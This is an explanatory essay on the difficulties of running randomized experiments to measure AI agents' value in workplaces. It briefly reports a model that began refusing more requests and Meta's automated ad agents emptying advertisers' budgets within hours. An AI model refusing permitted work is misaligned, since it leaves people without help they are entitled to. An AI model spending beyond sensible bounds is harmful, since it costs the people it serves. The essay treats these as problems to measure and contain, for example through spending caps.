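In a workplace, giving one person an agent often affects other people's results, which violates a usual assumption of experiments. If an agent helps half of a sales department take ten customers from the other half, the measured difference is 20 customers, even though the firm has gained none. Coding agents could have a similar effect when all developers share the same reviewers, because the extra code would also delay developers without agents. Randomizing whole offices avoids much of this problem but leaves far fewer independent cases.

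People in the comparison group may also get access to AI on their own. One of Paskov's experts notes that patients in a drug trial can hardly obtain the drug themselves, but anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Researchers have responded by lending participants restricted laptops or by letting them report violations afterward without penalty. In METR's first study, screen recordings showed only three violations in 54 tasks, but that was before developers came to depend on AI.

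Another objection is that the model changes during the test. One of the experts noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. If the change reaches all users of the agent at once, the comparison with the holdout is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. A firm deciding whether to renew a subscription may find that figure more useful. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of one version needs the developer to keep it fixed.

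Withholding a helpful tool costs money, as the table of designs shows, and in a hospital it could lead to deaths. But this objection holds only if the tool helps. The developers in 2025 were also confident that their tool helped, but they worked more slowly with it. If the agent does harm, the teams without it are better off. A firm can limit the loss by deciding in advance how strong the evidence must be before everyone gets the agent. Where refusing a good existing tool would be unreasonable, the firm can compare the new agent with that tool instead.

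Trials of ordinary size will usually miss rare harms. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, an experiment with 800 tasks has about an 8% chance of including even one. If each mistake costs $1 million, the average cost is $100 a task, which would wipe out a measured saving of $50. A trial can also miss harms that occur only at certain times. PPC Land reports that Meta's automated ad campaigns emptied some advertisers' budgets within hours in several incidents in April, and that prices rose tenfold for some around Valentine's Day. A trial in June would have found neither. An advertiser can limit such losses without knowing how often they occur by capping the agent's daily spending, for example at $500.
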